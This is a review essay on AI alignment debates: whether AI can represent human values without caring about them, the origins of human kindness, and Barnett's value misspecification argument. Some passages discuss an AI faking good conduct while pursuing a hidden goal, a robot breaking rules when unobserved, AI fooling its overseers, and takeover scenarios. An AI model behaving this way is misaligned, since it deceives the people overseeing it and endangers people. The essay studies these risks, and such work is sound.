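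Michael Cholbi replied that the patients don't have moral beliefs. On his view, they use moral words correctly without making the judgements those words normally express. Roskies answered in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006) that Cholbi couldn't explain the patients' behaviour without crediting them with moral beliefs. Yang objects that the experiments can't establish that the patients were sincere, and doubts that changes in skin conductance, which the experiments relied on, measure motivation. The patients' judgements also aren't entirely normal. Cima and colleagues point out that the patients are more willing than other people to approve of harming someone at close quarters for a greater good.

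Whether internalists are right matters little to the dispute about AI. An internalist can say that a mind which predicts every human moral verdict, but isn't motivated by any of them, isn't making moral judgements. But that only changes what we call the mind. It could still represent human values accurately without caring about them, and it would be just as dangerous. Internalism would be reassuring only if predicting moral verdicts accurately also produced the motivation to act on them, and neither side's argument shows that it does.

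The patients also don't show that someone can learn morality without ever being moved by it. A person who injures this part of the brain as an adult learned right and wrong with the brain intact, and may still be relying on that learning. Psychopathy develops early in life, so it is the better test of learning. It would be a mistake to treat the two groups as one and claim the advantages of both. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, reviewed brain-imaging studies and found mostly no relationship between psychopathy and the middle part of the frontal lobes.

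### From psychopaths to AI

If the separation between moral knowledge and concern in psychopaths is real, then losing whatever they have lost reduces a person's concern much more than their knowledge. This somewhat supports the weaker motivation claim, that minds without the evolved quirks mostly won't come to care unless someone steers them. It also counts against the idea that a mind must share every human feeling to know what humans value.

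But psychopaths are a biased sample for learning how often a missing quirk leads to missing concern. Clinicians pick them out partly because they seem callous, so it is no surprise that they don't care much. The sample also leaves out anyone who lacks the same quirk but grew up decent. Researchers would instead have to find people by the quirk they lack and then check how many of them are kind.

Psychopaths also have nearly all the quirks that an AI lacks. They feel hunger, boredom and pain, they can use their own brains as templates for other people's, and they grew up with parents, playmates and punishments. Their moral knowledge may depend on all of this, so it is weak evidence about whether a mind with none of it could learn the same things. Their indifference is also weak evidence about whether developers could train such a mind to care, because developers can directly adjust the connections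 in a language model, and nobody can do that in a psychopath's brain. Experimenters can at least look for the same separation between knowing and caring in language models, by checking whether a model that states a norm then breaks it.

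## Does kindness depend on the human brain? (2022–2025)

In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues against a hope he had heard from other alignment researchers, that an AI could become kind without a human brain or childhood. They reasoned that if an AI grows up among others, earning rewards for treating them well and penalties for mistreating them, there may be few ways for it to turn out unkind. It might not share people's taste in art or jokes, but it would want them to have what they value.

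Soares mentions one piece of evidence for the hope. Callous people can exploit kind ones, yet selection didn't make everyone callous. A likely reason is that people are good at spotting anyone who wants to make deals with them without caring about them.

He gives four reasons for doubt. Other traits could have served the same purpose for our ancestors as kindness did, the human form of kindness is full of accidental detail, empathy depends on how human brains work, and an AI that examines its own motives may discard its kindness. All four are about what an AI would want, so they support the motivation claim and not the representation claim.

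### Other ways to win trust

Kind people left more children than their less kind siblings, and Soares presumes this was because others trusted them and formed alliances with them. People can earn trust by taking on some of an ally's goals as their own, but also by dealing honestly over a long time. A mind whose thoughts its partners could read might not need to be kind either, and two machines could merge when they met. An AI rewarded for cooperating might learn any of these alternatives instead of kindness.

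This seems right, since a bank can deal honestly with its customers for decades without loving any of them. Cooperative behaviour during training is therefore weak evidence of kindness. But it doesn't follow that training will usually fail to produce kindness, because hominids could also build reputations for honesty, and they developed kindness as well.

### Studying the learner instead of its history

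Even an AI that learned to adopt other people's goals would still have to settle how much of those goals to adopt, how long to stay patient, which kinds of cheating to notice and how to deal with fakers. Humans have one detailed set of answers, which Soares traces to the conditions our ancestors lived in and the limited speed and energy of their neurons. He expects a very different mind to settle these details differently and end up with something people wouldn't recognise as kindness. For example, people know to watch for the kind of power that corrupts humans, but a slightly different kind might corrupt an AI without anyone watching for it.

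Soares was responding in part to shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed in 2022. They think of a person's values as many separate tendencies, each active in certain situations and strengthened by rewards over the person's lifetime. Genes can't contain a list of the people someone will love, since those people haven't been born when the genes form. On this view, evolution configured a learning process with rather crude rewards, which fairly reliably produces people who love their families and care somewhat about strangers.

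If so, researchers could study the learning process and copy the parts that matter, however strange its evolutionary origins. The Wright brothers didn't have to re-evolve birds, and aircraft that use the same aerodynamic principles carry far more than a ton, which no bird can lift. A reader who had reviewed most of the shard theory posts applied this reasoning to Soares's argument. The reader agreed that kindness won't appear by default and that rerunning evolution in the hope of getting it would fail. But the reader argued that the history affects a copy only through the design it led to, so an engineer who knew the design could ignore the history.

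Turner and Pope are also encouraged by how much people differ in kindness. Picking the kindest person out of a thousand takes about ten bits of selection, the information in ten yes-or-no answers (2^10 = 1,024). If so little selection yields someone much kinder than average, the learning process could probably produce even more kindness. A critic objected that people treat each other well partly because they are about equally strong, and that someone who had always been able to end a conflict by destroying the other side probably wouldn't be very kind. Defenders of shard theory replied that loving parents and vegans care about creatures much weaker than themselves.

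The comparison with flight is a good argument that an AI need not repeat human evolution to become kind, but it is a weaker reason to expect success soon. The Wrights could test a wing in a wind tunnel, whereas Turner admitted to having only parts of an explanation of how children come to care about others. Until that explanation is complete, nobody can be sure which parts of the human design an engineer could leave out.

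### Does sympathy come free with learning?

Soares's third reason depends most on the brain. It starts from the template account of why people wince at a crushed toe. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to an emotion, and several parts of it might serve the functions that pain serves in a person. Its model of a suffering human would then differ in format from its model of itself, and probably wouldn't cause anything like a pang.

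This is one example of how a differently built mind can respond differently to the same rewards. He says it doesn't prove that AIs will lack empathy. He suggests that someone who knew only about animals might expect every powerful vehicle to taste good if cooked for long enough.

Soares and the next two writers to argue over this point mostly use "empathy" for what Yudkowsky calls sympathy. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge argues that sympathy needs no special machinery. The brain has a small set of inborn rewards and punishments, such as the taste of food and the pain of a burn. Its world model can represent an enormous number of situations, most of which the animal has never been in. To plan, the brain has to guess how rewarding a new situation would be, so it learns a reward model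 that estimates this from how similar situations turned out.

The world model probably represents "I am getting a hug" and "Ahmed is getting a hug" in similar ways, since a separate set of concepts for oneself would take about twice the storage and twice the experience to learn. The reward model therefore assigns some of the value of one's own hug to Ahmed's. An animal whose inborn rewards were entirely selfish would still find other animals' pleasure slightly pleasant and their pain slightly painful.

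Millidge expects sympathy to be widespread among mammals and stronger towards similar creatures, and both seem to be true. In some experiments, rats wouldn't pull a lever for food if it gave another rat a painful shock, and people sympathise most with their own groups and with species closely related to ours. But a special mechanism that evolved to help relatives and allies would produce much the same pattern, so this evidence does little to separate the two explanations. A study of teenagers in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict fits Millidge's account a little better. The brains of teenagers on both sides responded at first to people from either group, and only then suppressed the response to the other side.

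An AI with a learned reward model might acquire sympathy for people in the same way, if it represented human states much as it represents its own. Millidge thinks training on human text makes this more likely and existing as software in a data centre makes it less likely. An AI that could calculate the exact value of every outcome, like Yudkowsky's paperclip agent, would not acquire sympathy this way.

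Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's motivational systems in search of ideas for AI safety, replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the spillover wouldn't last. Tofu and feta look alike and can both be eaten with a fork, he writes, but liking tofu doesn't make adults like feta. A child who loves tofu may feel well disposed towards the first piece of feta they see, but that feeling stops mattering once they taste it. Eating tofu and watching someone else eat it are also similar, but only eating it fills your stomach. The brain easily tells the two apart, so it should learn to value them separately.

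An invented example shows both effects. A learner values a hug by adding two numbers, one that applies to any hug and one that applies only to its own. Both numbers start at zero, and its own hugs give a reward of 1. After each hug, the learner subtracts the value it expected from the reward and adds half the result to each number that applied. Its first hug raises both numbers to 0.5, so it values a hug for Ahmed at 0.5 before seeing him get one. In each round after that, it first watches Ahmed get a hug and then gets one itself.

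| Rounds | Value of Ahmed's hug if watching it gives no reward | Value of Ahmed's hug if watching it gives an inborn reward of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The learner's sympathy fades if there is no inborn reward, because Ahmed's hugs never bring the learner any reward. If there is one, sympathy settles at the size of that reward. Byrnes thinks human sympathy must come from something like the inborn reward, because people submit to torture and radically change their lives for others, and a brief mistake in early childhood couldn't explain that.

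When Byrnes raised this objection to Millidge's essay, Millidge agreed that people often lose sympathy with age and experience. Millidge suggested that where they don't, the brain may have a mechanism that supplies a real reward when the spillover happens, which concedes most of Byrnes's point. Byrnes accepts that thinking of one's own happiness and thinking of Ahmed's will always overlap, and that evolution may have used this overlap to build our social instincts. So they mainly disagree about how much evolution had to add.

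One reader suggested that it might not have had to add anything. A small child depends on other people, so their wellbeing predicts the child's own, and caring about them benefits the child. Byrnes answered that he was forbidden to drive throughout childhood, yet started without hesitation as soon as he was old enough. He had dropped many other childhood habits, including his religious practices, when his situation changed, and he saw no reason why concern for his parents should be the exception. The driving example is persuasive, but the religious one is less so, because many people keep their childhood religion.

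Byrnes gives a strong argument against expecting sympathy to arise on its own, but it assumes that the learner keeps learning. An AI that stopped learning after training would keep whatever spillover it had at that point. Developers also choose what to reward, so they could in principle supply the 0.3 themselves. But they can reward only what they can detect, and an AI that merely appeared sympathetic would earn the reward as easily as one that was.

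### Byrnes's inborn social drives

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes sketched where the human reward might come from. He thinks the cortex and some other parts of the brain start out more or less random and learn during a person's life, while the hypothalamus and brainstem follow detailed genetic instructions and issue the inborn rewards. He thinks a small circuit there, which he calls the "compassion / spite circuit", rewards or punishes people according to how others seem to feel. Nobody has yet identified the circuit's cells, so it remains a hypothesis.

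A year later, in *Social drives 1* (2025), he sorted the circuit's rewards by whether someone sees the other person as a friend and whether that other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| You see them as a friend | Sympathy: their happiness feels good to you, and their suffering feels bad | Approval: it feels good when they like you or what you are doing |
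| You see them as an enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering feels good to you | Provocation: picking a fight with them feels good |

The problem with tofu and feta applies to these rewards too. People feel bad for a friend who is suffering in another country, although they can't see or hear anything that would trigger an inborn reaction. Byrnes explains this using the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for a spider that someone knows is behind the sofa. If the punishment came only from seeing the spider, a person could close their eyes, feel better and soon learn that hidden spiders are fine. He thinks the reward circuitry itself contains a predictor that reacts to the thought of the spider and sends a genuine punishment signal. In the same way, the thought of a distant friend in pain is actually unpleasant, so there is no error for the brain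 to correct.

Such a system has obvious faults. A person can stop the unpleasantness of seeing someone suffer by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or hardly a person, or believing that the sufferer is really doing fine. People can also feel sympathy for a teddy bear. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend instead of looking away. He thinks approval is part of the reason, because people enjoy imagining that those they admire see them as compassionate.

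Byrnes thinks approval matters enormously. He guesses that some people imagine how they look to others thousands of times a day, and that this is why they follow norms with pride even when nobody is watching. Ordinary rewards wouldn't have that effect on a robot. Byrnes expects that if an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever the robot followed a rule, the robot would come to want the engineer to notice it following rules, and would break them when it could do so unseen.

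He therefore expects AI that learns mainly from rewards to have no drive for approval unless programmers write one into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. He thinks copying the human circuit exactly would almost certainly be a bad plan, partly because the circuit may work only in someone with a human body who grows up at human speed in a human family. He would rather understand the drives and then design something suited to an AI.

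This account fits language models less well. They learned by imitating people who have these drives, and Byrnes agrees that they behave to some extent as if they wanted approval. He doesn't say whether that behaviour will last as models improve, because he doubts that language models will lead to the most powerful AI. So his theory gives a reason to think that an AI trained only on rewards might lack sympathy and the desire for approval, but little reason to expect the same of one trained first on human text.

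### Would an AI keep its kindness?

Soares's last reason would apply even if training worked at first. Suppose an AI is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthless strategies when it thinks about game theory. Once it notices the conflict, it might decide that game theory is right and replace its kindness with other tools that serve the same purpose. Or suppose it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to people it can't see, or by dropping it.

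His human example has the opposite outcome. Someone enjoys sneering at political opponents but has a faint doubt about it, and after enough reflection stops, although the pleasure was always stronger than the doubt. Soares argues from this that small differences in how a mind reflects can lead to large differences in what it does. That is plausible, and it makes the outcome hard to predict. To conclude that kindness would probably be lost, he also needs the premise that most ways of resolving these conflicts are bad for kindness, and that premise rests on his earlier reasons.

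The reader who had reviewed the shard theory posts made a good reply. An AI that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would avoid any change it could foresee destroying its altruism. The danger would come earlier, while the AI had some kindness but no settled view about whether to keep it. The reader agreed that this period would be hard to get through, and Turner had already listed a similar problem as an open question.

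Byrnes's theory suggests that reflection might change an AI's aims less than Soares fears. Byrnes thinks people revise their desires mainly because they want desires that others they admire would approve of. He expects an AI without that drive to mostly keep its aims and get better at pursuing them. If so, reflection would be unlikely to remove kindness from an AI that had acquired it, or to make an indifferent AI kind.

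### Would a trace of kindness be enough?

An AI could be far less kind than a good person and still leave people alive. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, made this point in a 2023 exchange with Soares. Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people and that the world should try hard to avoid one. But he disagreed that AI would almost certainly care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms.

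Christiano measured kindness by the share of its resources that a mind would use to give weak creatures what they want. He thought humanity's share was well over a millionth. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% sure that an AI's share would be under a trillionth. Even tiny shares would matter if an AI controlled a solar system. A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth, and a trillionth is roughly twenty times the power that humanity uses today.

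Humans are the only minds of this sort anyone has observed, and they are at least slightly kind. Christiano saw no strong argument that they are unusual in this respect. Selection hardly acts against such small amounts of kindness, so whether a mind has any depends on accidental details of its design. He also denied that people were just expecting AI to share a favourite human trait. People would ask whether an AI will like art only because they like art themselves, but any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind.

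Yudkowsky had listed about ten things that made humans kind, including trading favours, living among allies and using their own brains to model other people. He took the length of the list as a sign that kindness is a rare accident. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion, because each item seemed to add some kindness by itself. Suppose another mind has a one in five chance of having a counterpart to each item, independently of the others. If kindness needs all ten, its chance is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. The chance rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, if any one of them is enough for a trace of kindness. The list doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth, but the pessimists' near certainty depends on something like the first. Christiano added that AI has its own sources of kindness, since developers train it to imitate kind people and reward it for doing what people like.

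Soares replied that an AI could satisfy the preferences of weak creatures in many ways, most of them bad for the creatures. If it granted people's wishes, only the most careful people would survive the results. It would also have to decide what a baby's preferences require, and whether the baby should grow up. He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if they met a young alien civilisation, they would want to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted. Here too the dispute is about motivation, since Soares accepted that the AI could work out which kind of help people would endorse, but expected it to care about something else.

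Christiano answered that ordinary people who try to help some creatures will try something different if the creatures hate it. Nobody needs a complete theory of another species' preferences to realise that it doesn't want to die. Christiano is more convincing on this narrow point, since both he and Soares assume an AI that understands people well. Soares's point is stronger against the hope that a trace of kindness would give humanity a good future. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI with random drives would keep existing people and reshape them to its liking, rather than kill them.

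One of the pessimists' arguments did impress Christiano. Most human evolution happened before humans were clever, so natural selection could never remove kindness from minds that could see when it didn't benefit them. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Christiano agreed that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

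### One cause of kindness, or the only one

Even if Soares is right about where human sympathy came from, a mind without the same mechanisms might become kind in another way. His own first reason makes this more plausible. If several traits could have won our ancestors the trust that kindness won them, perhaps several mechanisms could produce kindness.

Conjecture's essay reports that crows and their relatives, like apes, comfort distressed companions, especially those that have just lost a fight. Birds' ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago, and birds have no cortex like a mammal's, so this behaviour, at least, doesn't require one. But comforting a companion might serve some selfish purpose. Birds also share a great deal with mammals, including brains that learn from rewards and, in these species, parental care, so they provide little evidence about a mind that has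 none of this.

Soares gives no reason to think that only the human quirk could produce kindness. His arguments support only the weaker claim that kindness probably won't appear by itself in a mind unlike ours. Byrnes expects AI to be ruthless by default, but he doesn't rule out that developers could build kindness in deliberately. He thinks programmers might one day write drives like sympathy and approval into an AI's reward function, though he has serious doubts about whether the approval drive would keep working in an AI that could rewrite itself or fool the people whose approval it wanted.

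## GPT-4 and the dispute over what pessimists had claimed (2023)

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. It mostly gave sensible answers to moral questions and mostly did what people meant when their instructions were loosely worded. Some readers of Yudkowsky's early essays thought he should now be less worried. He had imagined a wish-granting machine that, when asked to get a woman out of a burning building, blew her out of it, whereas GPT-4 could infer that she should come out alive. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger answered that they had always expected AI to understand people and had doubted only that it would care.

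Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, an institute that studies AI trends, thought this answer left something out. He made the point briefly in April 2023 and at length that October, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett grants that the pessimists never expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to be ignorant of human values. He also grants that GPT-4's good answers don't show that it cares about anyone. His argument is about value specification, which means producing a function for scoring outcomes that developers could give to an AI as its goal. As he remembers it, the pessimists also said this would be hard.

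An AI that understands human values doesn't automatically provide such a function, because it might lie about what it knows or refuse to answer. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly to anyone who asks. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a later model, ask whether it was good, and use the answers as a value function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He offered to bet against anyone who thought AI would fall short of that in the near future.

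So Barnett uses evidence against the representation claim to draw a conclusion about value specification, and leaves the motivation claim untouched. How much more hopeful this should make a pessimist depends on what the pessimist believed before, which is why so much of the argument was about who had said what. Suppose one pessimist had given humanity a 50% chance of specifying its values well enough and a 10% chance of getting an AI to pursue them once specified, which makes a 5% chance of doing both. If GPT-4 raises the first figure to 90%, the chance of doing both rises to 9%, which is nearly twice as high but still grim. Another pessimist, who had put the first figure at 90% all along, has no reason to change their mind.

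### The genie and the cauldron

The pessimists' favourite slogan in this dispute came from Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger was answering Richard Loosemore, who had argued that an AI smart enough to outwit humanity couldn't also be stupid enough to think that "make people happy" meant putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Bensinger thought Loosemore had missed the possibility that the AI might know people didn't mean this and do it anyway.

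His explanation depends on the order of events. Programmers write a simple first version, which he calls a seed AI, that rewrites itself until it is superintelligent. The superintelligence could easily work out what the programmers meant, but by then it is acting on the goal they gave the seed, which they chose before they or the seed understood human values well enough to get it right. The programmers can't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because it doesn't exist yet. They also can't tell the seed to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what "friendly" means, because they would have to write that instruction in code for a program that doesn't yet understand it.

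Barnett points out that the genie in the essay fully pursues the goal it was given but doesn't care what its makers intended, whereas people often use the slogan to mean that an AI will ignore the goal its makers chose. This is a fair reading. The essay supports the motivation claim for the finished superintelligence, but it traces the indifference to a failure of value specification years earlier.

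Soares's writing from a few years later contains the same mixture. In a 2016 paper on how machines could learn values, he wrote that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares treated the broom as a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and that maximizes its expected score. The score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. The broom also has no reason to stop, because if it is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might make it 99.1% sure, and flooding the room doesn't lower its score. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional AI.

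In the same talk he distinguished between people giving an AI its objective and the AI maximising it, and he thought both steps needed work. Barnett concludes that the pessimists expected two hard problems, one of which now looks much easier. He doesn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail badly at filling a cauldron.

Bensinger objected that the cauldron example was about the difficulty of ranking all possible outcomes so that an AI pushing for the top of the ranking would fill the cauldron and do no serious damage, not about an AI that misunderstands the word "fill". He read the talk correctly. But another commenter thought such a theory had to explain why engineers can now use ordinary training to aim AI systems at small, limited tasks every day. The commenter guessed that pessimists would expect this to stop working once an AI could make plans too complicated for people to supervise.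 If so, we can infer little from the cauldron example about an AI that only does things people can check.

### Three replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what a person would give a thumbs up. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into an AI's preferences, and said MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because it made what developers had to get into the preferences so large. He compared learning to predict people to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need them, but friction in the bearings isn't why nobody has built one.

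Barnett protested that he had said more than once he was not accusing anyone of expecting an ignorant superintelligence. He was right, and much of Yudkowsky's comment addressed an argument Barnett hadn't made. But Yudkowsky also answered Barnett's actual argument, by arguing that a value function outside an AI doesn't make the AI want what the function rates highly.

After several attempts to work out what Barnett was claiming, Soares answered that GPT-4 had solved the wrong part of value specification. In his view, the hard part is picking out something that stays good when a very powerful AI pursues it as far as it can, not knowing that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He thought that human-level answers to moral dilemmas don't settle what that would be, and that ordinary people couldn't write it down directly either.

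To illustrate his worry, suppose a model rates only one in 10,000 terrible plans as excellent. Someone who asks it about a dozen plans will almost certainly be fine. But an AI that searches through a million terrible plans for any that the model rates as excellent will find about a hundred, so the rating fails as a guide in the same way that distance from the burning building did.

Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement. He also thought the demand was inconsistent with the burning-building essay, where the information missing from the wish was the judgements the wisher would give. He has a point about the essay. But he accepted that a human-level value function might have strange faults if an AI optimised it to the extreme, and that someone would have to deal with them. He hoped that millions of AIs with roughly human abilities and decent values could help.

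Bensinger gave the best account of why preferences might be harder to get right than predictions. If an AI has false beliefs, he wrote, reality "bites back". A reasoning flaw that stops it from learning psychology will probably also make it worse at physics and economics, so almost any demanding task puts pressure on it to correct the flaw. But an AI that doesn't value human welfare is no worse at physics. Developers therefore get accurate beliefs as a by-product of training for general ability, but have to aim for good preferences specifically.

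One reader replied that developers choose which errors machine learning corrects, so if half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as much as mistakes about physics. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. If the AI's real goal is to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that making diamonds is the best way to get more digits in the long run, it will do exactly what the training rewards, so nothing in the training will push its real goal towards diamonds.

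Training can reward good conduct as directly as true beliefs, as the reader says, but Bensinger is right that rewarding good conduct doesn't determine why the AI behaves well. His example, though, requires an AI that already has its own goal and plans around its training. An AI that learns what to do before it can make such plans has no reason to fake good conduct.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, got Barnett to spell out a plan. Developers would ask a language model whether outcomes were good and use its answers to reward a second AI. Barnett gave this general strategy a better than 50% chance of working to his satisfaction, provided someone also solved inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained AI to pursue its intended goal. Kokotajlo said solving inner alignment sounded like basically the whole alignment problem. By this point, little of the dispute about specification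 remained. Barnett said he was uncertain how hard inner alignment was and saw no strong evidence either way, whereas the pessimists thought it extremely hard.

### Two meanings of "human values"

A commenter in the thread thought people were using "human values" in two ways. Barnett and most of the others meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do. The pessimists meant what people would value after ideal reflection, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Anyone can find out the first by asking GPT-4 or a stranger, but working out the second would require new moral ideas and arguments. The commenter thought coming up with those was about as hard as making new scientific discoveries, and well beyond GPT-4.

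This explains much of the confusion. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communication, he was thinking of cases that nobody has yet imagined and that people would have to argue about before they knew what they thought. GPT-4's answers to familiar dilemmas aren't evidence about those cases. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares gave one about the same kind of case. He didn't expect a model trained only on text from before 1990 to come up with anything like Yudkowsky's proposal if asked what superintelligent machines should do. He added that this was only a loose test of the ability he had in mind.

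The distinction is only a partial defense of the pessimists, however. Barnett pointed out that Yudkowsky had advised developers to first build an AI for a limited task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, rather than one that carries out humanity's ideal values. Yudkowsky thought that this might reduce the problem from impossibly difficult to insanely difficult, and part of what remained was telling the AI which results and side effects were acceptable. GPT-4 is clearly progress on that part. Yudkowsky has also written that by "alignment" he means only getting an AI that probably won't kill everyone, not one that matches human values exactly. Knowing that people don't want to die doesn't require a theory of ideal reflection, so by that standard GPT-4 already knows enough, and only the motivation claim remains.

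Yudkowsky had another reason for thinking GPT-4's moral knowledge was of little use. He would rather give a powerful AI goals such as having little impact on the world, or corrigibility, which roughly means letting people correct it and switch it off. He said such goals aren't in the training text, because humans don't have them. A reader objected that people write about these ideas all the time. The reader is right about the text, since a model can learn what corrigibility is from people who only discuss it. But descriptions of corrigible behaviour are much rarer than descriptions of kindness, so a model has less to learn from.

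### Had the pessimists changed their position?

The most common charge, which Barnett never made, was that pessimists used to believe a superintelligence wouldn't understand human values. This is false. Bensinger's slogan expresses the opposite of that belief. Soares wrote in the abstract of his 2016 paper that a machine clever enough to understand what its designers intended wouldn't necessarily act as they intended. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda makes the same point with the example of contraception. Yudkowsky told Shane Legg in 2008 that even an unfriendly AI would model people's moral reasoning accurately.

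Barnett's own charge, that pessimists had treated value specification as both hard and important, is well supported. Soares said almost exactly this in his remark about extracting preferences, and the 2017 agenda called writing out people's full intentions in a form that machines could use "implausible if not impossible". In 2023 Bensinger said that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a function with ordinary human judgement an important part of the problem. This is hard to reconcile with the agenda, or with a page that Barnett took to be by Yudkowsky, on a website about AI alignment. That page said that a function for the true value of any outcome would probably solve the whole problem. In Bensinger's defence, the function it described had to work on a complete physical description of the universe and get human values exactly right, which is far more than GPT-4 offers. The pessimists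 had rarely said how good the function needed to be, so each side could interpret the old texts by its own standard.

A passage in the same agenda supports the pessimists. It says that nobody could write a rule for recognising cats in pictures, but a program can learn to do it from examples, and that machines might learn people's intentions in a similar way. So MIRI had not said that values could only be specified by writing them out by hand. GPT-4 learned about values in roughly the way the agenda recommended, though much earlier than the agenda's authors expected.

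The pessimists admit they were wrong about the timing. Bensinger wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would be as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Some of Barnett's critics said this was a forecast of how soon AI would get from understanding language to that level of power, and had nothing to do with alignment. But Bensinger's 2013 argument depends on timing, because it requires a seed AI that can't understand an instruction to be friendly. It therefore doesn't fit language models, which learn about people first. He also wrote in 2013 that it is hard to set up training that rewards a machine for better and better answers to ethical dilemmas. Developers now do this routinely,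 but only while the people or models grading the answers can tell which is better.

The pessimists' emphasis also seems to have changed. In the 2017 talk, Soares said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good way for AI to learn values and in making sure that the AI maximised what it had learned. In 2023 he said that choosing what to aim a powerful AI at was less than 20% of the problem, and that most of the difficulty was in aiming it at anything at all. Soares explained that he used to begin with how easily values go wrong because most audiences needed to hear that first. That may be true, but readers could reasonably have taken that point for the main argument. Bensinger agreed that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment.

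Yudkowsky's denial also went too far in saying that MIRI was talking about preferences, not predictions, "always in every instance". That doesn't fit his 2008 remarks on communication, because an AI has to form the right concept before anyone can make it a goal. A later reviewer of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* wrote that nearly everyone in the field had changed their minds. According to the reviewer, they knew of no safe way in 2007 to get even an approximate account of human values into a convenient form, but had learned of one by 2023. The reviewer suspected that the pessimists, as often happens to people in middle age, had forgotten changing their minds.

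A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but thought he had worded it carelessly, so he restated it with less about what MIRI had said. Around 2015, people who worried about AI commonly imagined a machine that followed a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme. Language models usually do what people mean, so he thought this worry was misguided when applied to them. The restated argument is better than the original because it is about what models do and doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

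### Why knowledge makes the target cheap

A system can know human values without caring about them, but that knowledge could still make it easier to get the system to care, because it may reduce the information needed to specify those values as a goal. Let V stand for human values and K(V) for the length in bits of the shortest computer program that writes them out in full. Let W be a world model, meaning what a system has learned about the world, and let K(V|W) be the length of the shortest program that writes out V when it can look things up in W.

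K(V) could be very large. One commenter pointed out that if human values come from our genes, as Yudkowsky suggested in *Thou Art Godshatter*, they must be simpler than the human genome. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, which puts the limit at about six billion bits. This limit is rough because people also get values from their upbringing.

Now suppose that W already contains V as one of about a million features, or things the system can pick out and think about. If someone numbers the features, 20 bits are enough to name any of them, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. K(V|W) is then about 20 bits. The complexity is all in W, which the developers had to build anyway to get a capable AI.

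Developers already do something like this. When OpenAI researchers trained a model to write summaries that people liked, they needed a second model to score the summaries. They started with a language model already trained on a lot of text, so they didn't have to teach it what a summary was. They added a small component that outputs a single number, then trained the result to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer.

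However, 20 bits could equally well specify "what raters approve" or "what people say they value". Another reader of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* suggested that instead of asking GPT what is good, the code might ask it what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks is good, an instruction that is hardly any longer.

The commenter who put the argument in terms of description length concluded that a better world model doesn't help by itself. As the world model W improves, every goal gets easier to describe, so the improvement helps only if human values V become easier to describe than the alternatives. Suppose training favours simple goals, with each extra bit of description making a goal half as likely. The odds of getting V over a rival goal R are then 2^(K(R|W) − K(V|W)) to 1. The lengths in this table are invented.

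| Goal | Bits without a world model | Bits with a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Human values | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| What raters approve | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| What people say they value | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| The number of smiling faces | 10,000 | 20 |

Without a world model, the goal of smiling faces takes 990,000 fewer bits to specify than human values, so training would practically never produce an AI that cared about human values. With one, the two goals are equally likely. The commenter underrates this huge improvement. Yudkowsky was worried about crude goals like smiling faces when he criticised Hibbard, and a world model removes their advantage of being shorter. But it doesn't help against the goal of "what raters approve", which needed the same knowledge and so also becomes short to specify.

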